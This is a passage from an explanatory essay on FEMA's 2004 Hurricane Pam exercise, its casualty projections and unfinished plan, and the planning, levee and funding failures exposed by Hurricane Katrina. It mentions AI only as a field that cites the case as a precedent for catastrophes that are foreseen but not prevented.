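# Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina as a precedent for catastrophes foreseen but not prevented

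## The 2004 exercise: its origins, its scenario and its unfinished plan

In July 2004 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that organises federal help in disasters, held an exercise to plan for the flooding of New Orleans by a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam. The exercise's designers projected more than 60,000 deaths. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city and killed more than a thousand people in Louisiana. Two congressional inquiries found that governments had left undone much of what the exercise had shown they needed to do. People who worry about other foreseeable catastrophes, including those that advanced AI might cause, now cite the case as evidence that institutions can believe a warning and still not prepare adequately.

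New Orleans floods because much of the city lies below sea level, inside a ring of levees (embankments and floodwalls) that hold back the Mississippi River and Lake Pontchartrain. IEM's *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Functional Plan* (2004), the draft that came out of the exercise, describes the city as a bowl. A hurricane pushes a mound of seawater, called the storm surge, ahead of it. If the surge gets over the levees, they keep the water from draining out again, and the city's pumps can't remove it because they are under water too.

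Hurricane Pam was an exercise in preparedness, and its organisers decided early on that it would not cover mitigation. Emergency managers define mitigation as work done before a disaster to make it less likely or less severe, such as building stronger levees. Preparedness means the plans, supplies and training that make a later response possible. Response is the work done during and just after the disaster, such as rescue and medical care.

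### Five years of asking

The planning began in response to Hurricane Georges, which headed straight for Louisiana in late September 1998 but veered away at the last moment. A year later Colonel Michael Brown of the Louisiana Office of Emergency Preparedness (no relation to the Michael Brown who ran FEMA during Katrina) called together FEMA's regional office, the Army Corps of Engineers, state agencies and the parishes, Louisiana's equivalent of counties. He wanted to know what Georges would have done if it had stayed on course. The group soon concluded that a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane, the middle of the five-step scale of wind strength, would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

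On 14 August 2000 Brown asked FEMA to pay for a plan but got no response, according to the chapter *Hurricane Pam* in the Senate homeland security committee's 2006 report on Katrina. The next spring a new FEMA director, Joe Allbaugh, visited New Orleans, said he was surprised that no federal plan existed, and reportedly promised to support one. In August 2001 FEMA's regional director told headquarters that the planning "could save many lives". That October FEMA paid URS Corporation, a large engineering and security firm, $97,000 to gather information.

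The project team of state and federal officials first met on 18 and 19 December 2001. They expected a hurricane to strand 250,000 to 350,000 people, about a tenth of them with special needs. They decided to write "a hurricane operations plan – not a mitigation plan", which would set out what local government could do, what the state could and could not do, and what the federal government would therefore have to do. The choice was defensible, since FEMA does not build levees. But it meant that the officials took the flood as given, even though they were about to produce the most vivid estimate yet of the harm a flood would do.

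Sean Fontenot (2006), Louisiana's former chief emergency planner, told a Senate hearing in his statement *Preparing for a Catastrophe* that the money stopped in January 2002, when FEMA headquarters refused to pay, citing a budget shortfall, and left URS to do what it could alone. After Hurricane Lili that autumn, state and federal staff drew up a new budget and proposed to pay for the planning out of FEMA's mitigation funds, but headquarters refused again. Senate investigators found that the planning was also delayed because FEMA had moved staff to homeland-security work after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and because state and federal officials disagreed about the scope.

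Officials did not lack information. In May 2002 FEMA's regional office published the summary of a study that found about 100,000 people in greater New Orleans had no transport. URS delivered flood maps in 2003 and then a paper on long-term shelter. The paper assumed that 600,000 people would leave the city and that perhaps 90 percent of them would need housing while crews drained it, which could take up to a year.

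The project revived after 18 November 2003, when General John Gordon, a White House security adviser, came to New Orleans for a briefing. Fontenot, who was there, recalled that Gordon was astonished that no plan existed. Gordon reported back to the White House, and on 17 March 2004 FEMA headquarters told the state that funds were available. Fontenot believed Gordon had helped, but told investigators he was unsure how the money had come about. Wayne Fairley (2006), FEMA's regional head of response operations, traced it in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* to an initiative that FEMA began in 2003 to plan for catastrophes in the country's most vulnerable places, which does not rule out Gordon's help.

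### An exercise that wrote the plan

The state had to spend the money by 30 September 2004, the end of the federal financial year, and hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico peak in August and September, so the exercise had to happen by July. FEMA did not have a contractor until 24 May, when it chose Innovative Emergency Management (IEM), of Baton Rouge, which then had 53 days to prepare. IEM's bid was the only one FEMA received, according to a letter to the homeland security secretary from the House Committee on Government Reform (2005). The first task order was worth about $518,000.

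Emergency planners normally write a plan, train people on it, and only then run an exercise to find its faults. IEM's president, Madhu Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, put the cycle at two and a half to four and a half years. The organisers had only weeks, so they ran the exercise first. They would give several hundred officials a detailed imaginary disaster, ask how they would deal with it, and write the answers down as a plan. Fontenot objected at first but came to champion the idea, because it put the people who would run a response in charge of writing the plan. In his experience, planners working without them often produced plans nobody could use.

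Hurricane Pam was meant to produce a "bridging document" connecting the existing emergency plans of the parishes, the state and the federal government for this one kind of event. The exercise did not test a plan and had no formal evaluation, because no plan was finished. Fontenot said the organisers would have counted a 70 percent start as a success.

The organisers wanted 14 days with everyone present, but FEMA headquarters thought that too expensive, so the exercise ran for eight, from 16 to 23 July 2004. For the first three days, a small group from FEMA and the state discussed what each would request and send before the storm arrived. More than 300 people then joined for five days at the state's emergency operations centre in Baton Rouge. Each morning a National Weather Service forecaster briefed them on the day's imaginary weather, and the contractor, IEM, described the damage. Participants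 then split up among nine rooms, six with fixed subjects, such as search and rescue or shelter, and three whose subjects changed daily. Each group had a facilitator and a note-taker from IEM, and had to finish a set portion of the plan by the end of the day.

### The storm and its numbers

Fontenot asked the Weather Service for a slow Category 3 storm that would overtop the levees, on roughly the track Georges would have followed if it had not turned. He wanted to show that a catastrophe did not require a Category 4 or 5. The forecasters and IEM supplied the other details, including sustained winds of 120 miles an hour, 20 inches of rain and 10 to 20 feet of water in the city. The storm's slowness mattered more than its wind, because a slow hurricane builds a higher surge and, by Beriwal's account, nine in ten hurricane deaths are drownings.

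In the Pam scenario, water flowed over the levees but the levees held. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, said the state had dropped the possibility of a breach, where a levee gives way, because FEMA cut the budget. In the draft plan, however, the planners called a flood without breaches the worst case, apparently because unbroken levees would keep the water in. They planned to drain the city by opening floodgates and deliberately cutting holes in the levees. Their reasoning makes sense for drainage but is a poorer basis for planning rescues, since water from a breach can arrive with very little warning.

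The projected casualties, in the rounded form Collins used, were 175,000 people injured, 200,000 sick and as many as 60,000 dead. The unrounded figures appeared in September 2005, when the Associated Press obtained a 412-page version of the plan. Its story, which CBS News published as *Simulation Predicted Storm's Havoc*, gave 187,862 injured, 196,395 ill and 61,290 dead. These totals are more exact than any model can forecast because IEM added them up from parish estimates, which it made to give each local official something concrete to plan with.

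Sources give three death tolls for the Pam scenario. IEM's estimate was 61,290, and the 60,000 in the slides that FEMA staff showed two days before Katrina is the same estimate rounded down. The third, 67,000, appears in the Senate report, which cites a file of state documents on the exercise, and Senator Joseph Lieberman used it at the hearing. Neither source includes an explanation for the higher number. IEM's figure is better supported, since the August 2004 draft has 61,000 and Beriwal testified to 61,290.

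Beriwal explained most of the method at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing published as *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006). IEM first estimated how many people would leave in time, using academic and Army Corps studies of how Louisianans had behaved in earlier storms. It then asked each parish's emergency manager whether the estimate for that parish was credible given current plans and resources. Combining the adjusted estimates, IEM projected that 36 percent of 1.9 million residents and tourists would evacuate. The flood depths came from the Weather Service's standard surge model. Beriwal did not tell the senators what share of the people left behind IEM expected to die, but the arithmetic implies about one in twenty.

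The estimate was therefore conditional on the storm coming and on governments doing no better than they then expected to do, and it depended heavily on the 36 percent. Fontenot recalled that the parishes accepted the death toll but that several federal participants thought it too high. The organisers tried to keep such arguments short because they feared that participants would spend the week disputing the numbers and write no plan.

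The evacuation figures are hard to reconcile. Summaries of the exercise usually give 300,000 as the number of people who did not leave, and FEMA had told IEM to plan for 300,000 to 350,000 trapped by floodwater. *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), FEMA's closing press release, puts the number of evacuees at more than a million. But if 36 percent of 1.9 million residents evacuated, only about 680,000 left and 1.2 million stayed. The 300,000 may have been only those in the flooded districts, since the scenario covered 13 parishes and 12,000 square miles.

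The FEMA work order of 2001 had described almost the same flood, 14 to 17 feet deep, and put the possible toll at 5,000 dead within the city. Three years later, the projection for the whole region was 60,000. Officials had agreed for years on what the disaster would look like, but much less on how many people it would kill.

### What the planners left out

The most consequential omission was evacuation before the storm's arrival. It was in the first proposal, a list of 14 subjects that Fontenot drew up with FEMA's regional staff. In April 2004 FEMA officials judged the list too expensive, and the state cut evacuation and five other subjects.

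Those involved said evacuation was cut because earlier studies and plans had covered it, whereas hardly anyone had planned for the days after landfall. Beriwal testified that every hurricane exercise in the region for 20 to 25 years had dealt only with evacuation. Fairley told investigators that the state felt it had evacuation under control, and Louisiana law did make it a state and local duty. Spending a small budget on other subjects was reasonable, but it left a gap in the exercise, because the existing plans had not solved the problem of the 100,000 people without cars. Fairley conceded at the hearing that evacuation had turned out to be a very important element.

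Security and communications were also postponed. Beriwal told congressional investigators that both had been on the agenda, but that planning for displaced schoolchildren took precedence. IEM expected the storm to put some 250,000 children out of school, and the participants had discovered that no plan for them existed. Command and control, feeding, and reuniting families were also left for later workshops, which never took place.

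Some of the most important officials were also absent. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reported Collins's complaint that FEMA's director, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans had all stayed away, whereas the governors of New Jersey and Connecticut had attended a terrorism exercise in their states. Hurricane Pam produced only a draft, but Mark Wallace, one of the FEMA staff who designed the exercise, told the committee's investigators that it could have produced binding agreements if those three had been present.

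### The plan from August 2004 to August 2005

IEM delivered that draft on 6 August 2004. It was 120 pages long, with a notice at the front that nobody had edited it for correctness. Some parts are very specific. The chapter on draining the city, for example, sets a target of repairing 80 percent of the pumping stations within 60 days. Under other headings, such as personnel and communications, the entry is "TBD" (to be determined).

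The organisers planned a follow-up session for September but postponed it because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel. FEMA officials blamed "DHS taxes", their name for money that the new parent department took out of the agency's budget. Fontenot gave a more exact explanation. He said FEMA was paying for the project with funds left over at the end of the financial year, which federal budget rules did not allow it to spend on travel by federal staff. That fits the contract record, which shows that FEMA still had money for the project that month. On 23 September 2004 it issued IEM a second task order, worth $199,969, to complete the plan. The Senate committee pointed out that the state could have found the $15,000 itself.

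About 100 officials met in New Orleans from 29 November to 3 December 2004 for a follow-up workshop on shelter, housing and medical care. The House inquiry listed this workshop and another in August 2005, while the Senate report listed only workshops in July and August 2005. Beriwal and Fairley both listed all three, so each inquiry seems to have missed one.

By January 2005 IEM had produced five versions of the planning documents. The state wanted a second exercise as large as the first, covering transport, communications and security among other things, but learned there was no money for it. Instead, it got a workshop on transport from 25 to 29 July 2005.

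There the participants reported that they had finished planning how to distribute supplies, but that planning for buses and their passengers was "less than 10% done". Joseph Matthews, the head of emergency preparedness in New Orleans, said the city had reserved buses but had no qualified drivers for them, and had not finished negotiating with other transport companies. The group wrote a timeline that called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in position 50 hours before landfall. Beside the buses they wrote "Local/State/Federal", but not how many each would send. When senators asked about this line six months later, the witnesses agreed that the parishes came first, then the state, then Washington. Fontenot added that there would normally be no disaster declaration 50 hours before a storm, and that without one the federal government had no authority to hand over its buses.

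The last workshop took place in Carville, Louisiana, on 23 and 24 August 2005. About 80 officials refined the medical plan, including the staging areas where doctors would sort and treat people brought in by boat and helicopter. They did not work out how to evacuate patients from flooded hospitals and nursing homes, a problem that FEMA and the state had listed in their proposal of August 2001. According to CBS News, their update reached FEMA headquarters on 3 September, five days after Katrina came ashore. IEM hurried out a draft of the transport plan from July and delivered it to FEMA on 27 August, two days before landfall.

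## Katrina in August 2005 and the dispute over what the exercise achieved

When IEM's draft transport plan reached FEMA on Saturday 27 August 2005, Katrina was already a Category 3 hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico. It had crossed southern Florida on Thursday night, and forecasters expected it to hit the Florida panhandle next until Friday afternoon, when they moved the expected landfall west to Mississippi and south-eastern Louisiana. According to the Senate committee's chapter *Hurricane Pam*, FEMA's briefing slides for 9 a.m. on Saturday showed a path directly over New Orleans. The slides included the Pam projection of 60,000 dead and more than a million displaced, and a prediction that Katrina's impact would exceed it.

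FEMA staff sought out the plan that weekend. Patrick Rhode, the acting deputy director, asked for a copy on Saturday and learned that colleagues were already making more copies. William Lokey, who ran federal operations in Louisiana, called in IEM's planners to "remind people what people had agreed to". Early on Sunday morning, the night manager of the federal coordination centre wrote to her director that the plan gave federal agencies several tasks that nobody had yet dealt with.

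Later that morning the mayor, Ray Nagin, ordered the first mandatory evacuation in the city's history. By then Katrina had reached Category 5, but it weakened overnight and came ashore south-east of New Orleans at 6:10 on Monday morning with winds of about 125 miles an hour. Most of the city probably had only Category 1 or 2 winds, according to the National Hurricane Center's official account, *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown, 2023). But the storm was enormous, and its surge overtopped some levees and broke others. Within a day or so water up to 20 feet deep covered about 80 percent of the city. Engineers finished pumping it out on 11 October.

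### The toll and the projection

Katrina killed far fewer people than FEMA's slide implied. The official total is now 1,392, though many older sources give 1,833, which Florida Tech credits to the Hurricane Center's first report. The center lowered its count in January 2023, after two studies used medical logs of more than 1,000 victims from Louisiana and Mississippi. Knabb and colleagues now list 520 direct deaths, 565 indirect deaths (318 of them from heart and circulatory disease) and 307 with no identified cause. The older total used Louisiana's broadest count, 1,577, which included evacuees who died in other states. Researchers estimated 1,491 deaths by comparing deaths around the time of the storm with 30 years of normal death rates, so the lower official figure looks about right.

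IEM's president, Madhu Beriwal, gave senators a long comparison of Pam and Katrina in January 2006. These are some of the figures from it.

| | Projected for Pam | Katrina, as of January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| In public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | about 60,000 |
| Displaced | 1.1 million | 1 million |
| Buildings destroyed | 233,986 | 250,000 homes |
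| Schoolchildren displaced | 252,327 | more than 247,000 |
| Hospitals affected | 15% across 13 parishes | all in New Orleans |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | about 1,100, with 3,000 missing |

Beriwal was entitled to be proud of much of this. IEM had 53 days to produce the projections, and those for homes, schools and displacement were very close. The match is not always as good as the comparison suggests. Beriwal listed 18 inches of rain for Katrina, while Knabb and colleagues give 8 to 12 inches for south-eastern Louisiana. The projections for evacuation and deaths were far off. The arithmetic doesn't support the obvious inference that the error on evacuation explains the error on deaths, which Beriwal drew in telling senators that "the effect of this high evacuation rate is quite clear".

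Take the usual summary of Pam, in which 300,000 people stayed and about 60,000 of them died. That is a death rate of 20 percent. For the real flood, Jonkman and colleagues (2009), in *Loss of life caused by the flooding of New Orleans*, put the death rate among people exposed to the water at about 1 percent. They worked from preliminary data on 771 deaths, so depending on which deaths one counts, a 1 percent rate implies that somewhere between 50,000 and 80,000 people were in the flood. That fits the roughly 60,000 whom rescuers picked up. With 70,000 as a working figure, the comparison is:

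- Pam: 300,000 people × 20% = 60,000 deaths
- Katrina: 70,000 people × 1% = 700 deaths

The projected toll is about 86 times the real one. The projection had about 4 times as many people in the water and a death rate 20 times as high. At Pam's rate, the flood would have killed 14,000 of the 70,000 people who stayed. If 300,000 had stayed, 3,000 would have died at Katrina's rate.

The 300,000 figure is doubtful, since IEM's own evacuation rate of 36 percent implies that 1.2 million people stayed across the 13 parishes. Using the larger figure reduces Pam's death rate to about 5 percent but leads to the same conclusion. If 80 to 90 percent of people left before Katrina, between 190,000 and 380,000 stayed, and 1,100 deaths among them is a rate of 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Higher evacuation then explains a factor of 3 to 6 in the gap between Pam's death toll and Katrina's, and the lower death rate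 among those who stayed explains a factor of 9 to 17.

Rescuers must have kept the real death rate down, but the simplest explanation for most of the gap is that IEM's projected death toll was much too high. Jonkman and colleagues found that a death rate of 1 percent is normal for past floods. They also found that people died at the highest rates near severe breaches, and Pam's scenario, unlike Katrina, had no such breaches. FEMA's 2001 work order described a scenario with 5,000 dead and 250,000 to 350,000 stranded, a death rate of 1.4 to 2 percent. The federal officials who told the organisers in 2004 that 60,000 was too many were probably right, and the difference between 60,000 and 1,100 is not a measure of the lives Hurricane Pam saved.

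### Four accounts of the exercise

The preface to *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of the House Select Bipartisan Committee that investigated Katrina, has the best-known verdict: "This crisis was not only predictable, it was predicted." The 9/11 Commission had blamed the attacks of 2001 on a failure of imagination. The committee's members thought Katrina was different, because officials had imagined it in detail and then not done enough. Their formal finding on Pam was milder than the preface. It said that officials had carried out the exercise's lessons incompletely, but it credited the exercise with some benefits. State health officials, for instance, said it had made them think about how to evacuate hospitals and the shelter for people with special needs in the Superdome.

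Beriwal argued that the unfinished plan had still saved lives, and several officials agreed. Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former director of response, told Senate investigators that without the exercise the response "would not have even gone as well as it did". In testimony, Beriwal cited a federal official's guess that responders had used almost 75 percent of the plan to some degree. But Beriwal headed IEM, the company FEMA had paid to write the plan, and some of the examples show only that IEM had estimated well. The planners expected to need 1,000 shelters and responders opened 956, but they would have opened shelters without the plan. The medical staging areas are better evidence, because two of the three university campuses the planners had picked for them did open.

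Local and federal officials disagreed about who had let whom down. Walter Maestri, the emergency manager of Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, regarded Pam as a "contract" setting out what each party would do. He expected no help from FEMA for the first 48 to 72 hours, then trucks with water, food and ice once the state had cleared the roads. He told the Select Bipartisan Committee's staff that substantial relief took 11 days to arrive.

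Scott Wells, FEMA's deputy coordinating officer in Louisiana, answered by listing what the state had not done. It was supposed to write detailed plans for search and rescue, rapid assessment teams, medical evacuation, shelter and temporary housing, the distribution of supplies, and debris removal. A senior state emergency official had set these priorities, but Wells saw some progress only on medical evacuation. He said he had pressed state officials for "hasty plans" just before landfall and they had refused. He also said that the state had agreed to learn and practise a unified command system but never did so, and that this led to major control problems during Katrina.

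Both men could be right, because Wells was talking about plans the state was supposed to write and Maestri about trucks FEMA was supposed to provide. They conflict directly only on the distribution of supplies. Wells called the state's planning for it unfinished, but participants in the July 2005 workshop had reported it complete. Beriwal's account of the document favours Wells, since she said IEM meant it as a sort of to-do list for state and local officials to turn into working plans. The Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), supports Maestri on the trucks. It found that FEMA's leaders had not arranged adequate contracts to transport supplies, although Pam had put them on notice. The Pam document itself was still an unsigned draft, so "contract" is too strong a word for it.

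Other critics, whose complaint the Select Bipartisan Committee reported, objected that Pam was about managing the aftermath and did nothing to make the catastrophe smaller. The committee ended its chapter by asking whether a plan that leaves 300,000 people in a flooded city and 60,000 dead is acceptable. That is a little unfair, because the planners were given those numbers as a starting point. But nobody in the exercise had the job of reducing them, whether by getting more people out beforehand or by strengthening the levees.

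The Senate committee mostly agreed with the House committee but accepted some of Beriwal's case. In the *Overview* of its conclusions, it wrote that officials had used ideas from the drafts "with some success", but that many of the exercise's warnings were "either ignored or inadequately applied". It blamed FEMA for poor preparation and Louisiana for not covering the gaps in federal funding. It explained why the organisers had cut pre-landfall evacuation from the exercise, and on that subject it criticised the governments responsible for moving people rather than the organisers.

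### Contraflow

The great success of that weekend was contraflow, in which the police reverse a motorway's inbound lanes so that all traffic leaves the city. Governor Kathleen Blanco started it at four on Saturday afternoon and ended it at five on Sunday. Blanco testified that more than 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before landfall, and the Senate committee called it the largest evacuation of a threatened population ever.

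State officials told the Select Bipartisan Committee's staff that Hurricane Pam had greatly improved the contraflow plan. They had adjusted traffic lights, arranged for roadworks to stop and coordinated more closely with private companies. It's hard to tell how much of this came from Pam, since its organisers had dropped pre-landfall evacuation from the programme. The small group that discussed pre-storm requests in July 2004 may have touched on traffic. But the committee also credited "previous hurricanes", and a real evacuation teaches a traffic engineer much more than a discussion does. Beriwal attributed the high evacuation turnout mainly to good forecasts and heavy media coverage, but added that officials had surely acted with Pam's projected death toll in mind. That is plausible, and the frightening projection may have been the exercise's main contribution to the evacuation.

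Contraflow also partly supports the organisers' decision to leave evacuation to the state, because the state was prepared to evacuate people with cars. The Senate committee found that Louisiana "successfully evacuated people with vehicles who wanted to leave". For the 100,000 or so people without cars, the city's emergency plan included a promise of transport but no arrangements for providing it. The state transport department had accepted responsibility for arranging vehicles under the state's own plan but, according to the committee's *Overview*, had done nothing to prepare.

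### The buses

The workshop's participants wanted the 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in the July 2005 timeline to take rescued people to shelters after landfall. They wanted them in place beforehand so that the buses could start moving stranded people as soon as the storm had passed. Later accounts are often unclear about this purpose.

Fifty hours before Katrina's landfall was about four o'clock on Saturday morning, some hours before FEMA's slide and only 12 hours after forecasters first predicted that the storm would hit that stretch of coast. No government could have found 1,200 qualified drivers overnight. The target made sense only if somebody had signed contracts in advance, and nobody had signed any. According to the chapter *Hurricane Pam*, federal, state and local representatives were "keenly aware of the critical need for buses", yet no level of government arranged them.

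The target number of buses was also uncertain. Jules Hurst, a FEMA transport supervisor at the workshop, recalled that when he asked for a number to plan with, the others told him to expect 75,000 evacuees a day for ten days. He replied that he would need 5,000 buses a day. The timeline included 600, about an eighth of that, but even 600 might have helped considerably in the actual flood. At 50 seats each, they could have carried 30,000 people in one trip, about half the number rescuers eventually pulled out.

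The transport plan was only a month old and less than 10 percent done, as defenders of the exercise can fairly say, but officials had known since the July workshop that the main obstacle was the city's lack of drivers. The Senate committee found in *Hurricane Katrina* that all three levels of government still failed to retain drivers for the evacuation before the storm. More workshops would have helped only if one had ended with a named agency agreeing to hire drivers. Maestri's idea of a contract does not fit this case, because the timeline did not assign any government a definite share of the buses. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, did promise buses to Louisiana's leaders during the crisis, but the committee found that he failed to deliver them.

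### Rescue

Pam's planners wanted boats and helicopters to drop people at the nearest dry ground and go straight back for more, a method they called "lily-pad" rescue. Paramedics there would pick out the worst cases, and other crews would then drive everyone to medical staging areas.

Rescuers did the first half very well. *Hurricane Katrina* counts about 60,000 people rescued, 33,000 of them by the Coast Guard and 21,000 by the state's wildlife department and the out-of-state crews helping it. They managed this although the city's fire department had no boats, the police had five, and the National Guard had parked many of its own boats and high-water vehicles at a barracks that flooded.

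Crews left many of the people they rescued on patches of dry ground without food or water, and for days no vehicles came to take them elsewhere. The Senate committee called the concept "only half successful".

Beriwal counted lily-pad rescue among the exercise's achievements and said that the participants had developed the idea. They worked it out in detail, but it was not entirely new. Minutes from the December 2001 planning meeting show that the state already intended stranded people to gather on dry stretches of levee or motorway where boats could reach them. The Coast Guard, which carried out more than half of the rescues, had also planned and trained extensively for disasters. Pam added the chain of care and transport after the drop-off, which depended on the missing buses. Where that chain worked, it helped many people, and Beriwal testified that almost 100,000 passed through two of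 the medical sites.

### Ignored, unfinished or misdirected

Officials copied the plan, read it through the night and used parts of it, but they ignored, or at least failed to act on, particular warnings in it. The clearest example is the warning about a shortage of drivers.

The plan was unfinished, and in one area this probably led to deaths. In an e-mail sent at 5:30 on the morning of landfall, the federal health desk acknowledged that planning to evacuate patients left in hospitals "was never completed". Of the 771 deaths that Jonkman and colleagues analysed, 106 occurred in hospitals and public shelters in the flooded area. Newswise's *Flooding and Fatalities Due to Hurricane Katrina*, a press summary of the study, lists the causes as a lack of medical services, chronic illness, heart attacks and strokes brought on by stress, and violence. Another 147 people died outside the flooded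 area. Together the two groups account for about a third of the deaths, and a finished plan, with buses, might have saved many people in both.

The other 518 people died from direct exposure to the flood, mostly by drowning. Faster rescue would have saved some of them, but evacuating them beforehand or keeping the water out would have been surer, and Hurricane Pam covered neither. "Misdirected" is therefore the most serious of the three charges, though it applies more to the whole system of planning than to the exercise. FEMA's planners left the levees to the Army Corps of Engineers and evacuation to the state and the city, which had a good plan for drivers and almost nothing for everyone else. Completing the Hurricane Pam plan would have improved care for people after the flood, but tens of thousands would still have been in the city when the levees broke.

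## Why a danger that officials accepted was not reduced

Few officials seem to have doubted that a hurricane could flood New Orleans. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) quotes a December 2001 Houston Chronicle story reporting that FEMA had ranked such a flood among the three most likely and most catastrophic disasters facing the country. Scientists told the newspaper that the storm would strand at least 250,000 people and probably kill one in ten of them. Federal and state officials took this sort of forecast seriously enough to pay for an exercise about it.

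Officials accepted the danger, so people have blamed the failure to reduce it on bad engineering, the shift to counter-terrorism after 2001, the psychology of rare events and the incentives of elected politicians. These explanations are largely compatible because they mostly account for different failures.

### Levees and floodwalls

After Hurricane Betsy flooded part of the city in 1965, Congress made the Army Corps of Engineers responsible for designing and building the region's hurricane defences. The local levee boards paid 30 percent of the cost and maintained the finished defences. The Corps expected the work to take about 13 years, but by the time Katrina arrived, budget cuts had pushed the completion date back to 2015.

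The Corps built for a "standard project hurricane", a model storm that it had begun developing with the Weather Bureau in 1959. Its winds were only 100 miles an hour, Category 2 on today's scale, though some of its other features were closer to Category 4. The modellers left out the most violent storms, such as Camille in 1969, because they were so unusual. This was a poor basis for a safety standard, because the unusual storms are the ones that flood cities. The Corps kept its construction plans even after the Weather Bureau's successor recommended a stronger model.

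The Corps's own inquiry after Katrina, the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force (IPET), found that designers had given little thought to what would happen if a storm exceeded the model. It called the defences "a system in name only", according to Processing Magazine's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina*.

Much of the damage followed from that neglect. IPET found that overtopping and erosion caused all but four of the major breaches, as quoted in a National Academies review. Water poured over the levees and washed away the soil on the dry side until the levees collapsed. The Senate committee's chapter *Why the New Orleans Levees Failed* summarises the work of engineers who thought that loose rock or concrete slabs there would probably have prevented some of these failures at fairly low cost. Some walls had also sunk more than two feet since the Corps built them.

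The other four breaches happened before the water reached the level the walls were supposed to withstand. Three of them, on the 17th Street and London Avenue drainage canals, let in most of the water that filled the centre of the city. They were so deep that Lake Pontchartrain kept draining into the streets after the surge had gone down. The wall at 17th Street gave way when the water was about five feet below the top.

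These floodwalls were I-walls, concrete panels on steel sheets driven into an earth levee. The rising water pushed the wall back and opened a gap at its base on the canal side. Water filled the gap and pressed on the buried steel. At 17th Street, a layer of weak clay beneath the levee then slid sideways and carried the wall with it.

The Corps had produced almost the same failure in a large field test in 1985. Rogers, Kemp and colleagues (2015) explain in *Interaction between the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Orleans Levee* that its engineers did not see the gap because they had covered it with a tarpaulin, partly to stop leaks. The engineers concluded that driving the steel beyond a certain depth was a waste of money, and specified 17 feet where the ground required 31 to 46. This saved about $100 million. The Corps had dismissed its board of outside geotechnical advisers in 1978, also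 to save money, so no independent experts checked the result.

At first, many people blamed the split between the Corps and local agencies. Raymond Seed, a Berkeley engineer, told senators in November 2005 that "no one is in charge". He said the Corps had wanted floodgates at the mouths of the canals, but feuding local boards had forced it to build walls. Ten years later Seed co-wrote a paper with Rogers that corrected this account. The levee board's minutes showed that the Corps itself had recommended walls for the 17th Street Canal. It had preferred gates on the other two canals because they were cheaper, and apparently thought both designs equally safe. The local boards had sensibly objected that gates would stop the city from pumping out rainwater during a storm.

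Seed's correction is more credible because he was retracting his own claim, although one of his co-authors belongs to Levees.org, a group that campaigns to hold the Corps responsible. Divided responsibility did cause harm elsewhere. Seed's team photographed a stretch of levee with five different heights within 100 yards. But the Corps alone decided how deep to drive the steel. In June 2006 its commander, Carl Strock, accepted accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees*.

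Officials had predicted only part of what happened in Katrina. They expected a storm too big for the levees to send water over the top. That is roughly what happened east of the centre of New Orleans, although the levees there then collapsed. In the centre, fairly new walls failed under a load they should have carried. Hurricane Pam's planners never considered that kind of failure. Building higher walls, the obvious remedy for the flood they did consider, would have left the weak foundations in place.

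Irons argues that the Corps had known about the threat of breaches since the early 1980s, when a contractor, Eustis Engineering, warned that dredging the 17th Street Canal could cause a "blow-out". In 1993 a construction firm, Pittman, complained that the soil was too weak to build on, and later lost a legal claim over it. But Irons was writing before the inquiries had finished, and Rogers and colleagues found nothing in the record to suggest that Corps engineers thought their choices endangered the city. The Corps probably had the clues but never connected them, which is a serious failure but a different one from ignoring an accepted danger.

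### Terrorism and FEMA's budget

FEMA joined the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. The sociologist Kathleen Tierney, who directed a disaster research centre in Colorado, argued within weeks of Katrina that the move had made the country less safe. In *The Red Pill*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Tierney pointed out that the department required communities to plan for 15 scenarios, 13 of which involved terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or epidemics. The other two, a hurricane and an earthquake, were included only because a few senior officials kept pressing for them.

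The Senate committee's chapter *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)* gives a lot of evidence for Tierney's view. The department refused FEMA's request for $100 million for catastrophic planning in the 2004 fiscal year, and the next year it refused another $100 million for a housing plan and better response teams. The national emergency response teams, which had 125 to 175 members after the 2001 attacks, shrank to about 25. In June 2004, weeks before the Pam exercise, FEMA's own field coordinators wrote to its director, Michael Brown, that these teams had "zero funding for training, exercises, or team equipment". Brown didn't reply, and later said he had been unable to get the money.

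Some of the counter-terrorism money was useful for hurricanes too. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, told Fortune (2020) that local officials could use such grants to build up search and rescue for both kinds of emergency. The Senate committee thought taking preparedness grants away from FEMA was a mistake, but found no evidence that putting FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security was itself a problem. FEMA had also done badly as an independent agency, and a review panel called it "a patient in triage" after Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

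The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. FEMA left Louisiana's request for a plan unanswered in August 2000, a year before the September 11 attacks, and paid for Hurricane Pam in 2004, well after them. Counter-terrorism helps explain why planning went slowly after 2001 and why FEMA was so short of people and equipment when Katrina hit. It can't explain why the Corps misread its floodwall test in 1985.

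### Predictable surprise

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, two management scholars, use "predictable surprise" for a crisis that leaders had "all the data and insight they needed" to recognise but did not act to prevent. Irons tests Katrina against the four traits they list:

- Leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself.
- People in the organisation can see it getting worse.
- Fixing it is expensive now and brings no immediate benefit.
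- People tend to keep a status quo that still works, and some have an interest in protecting it.

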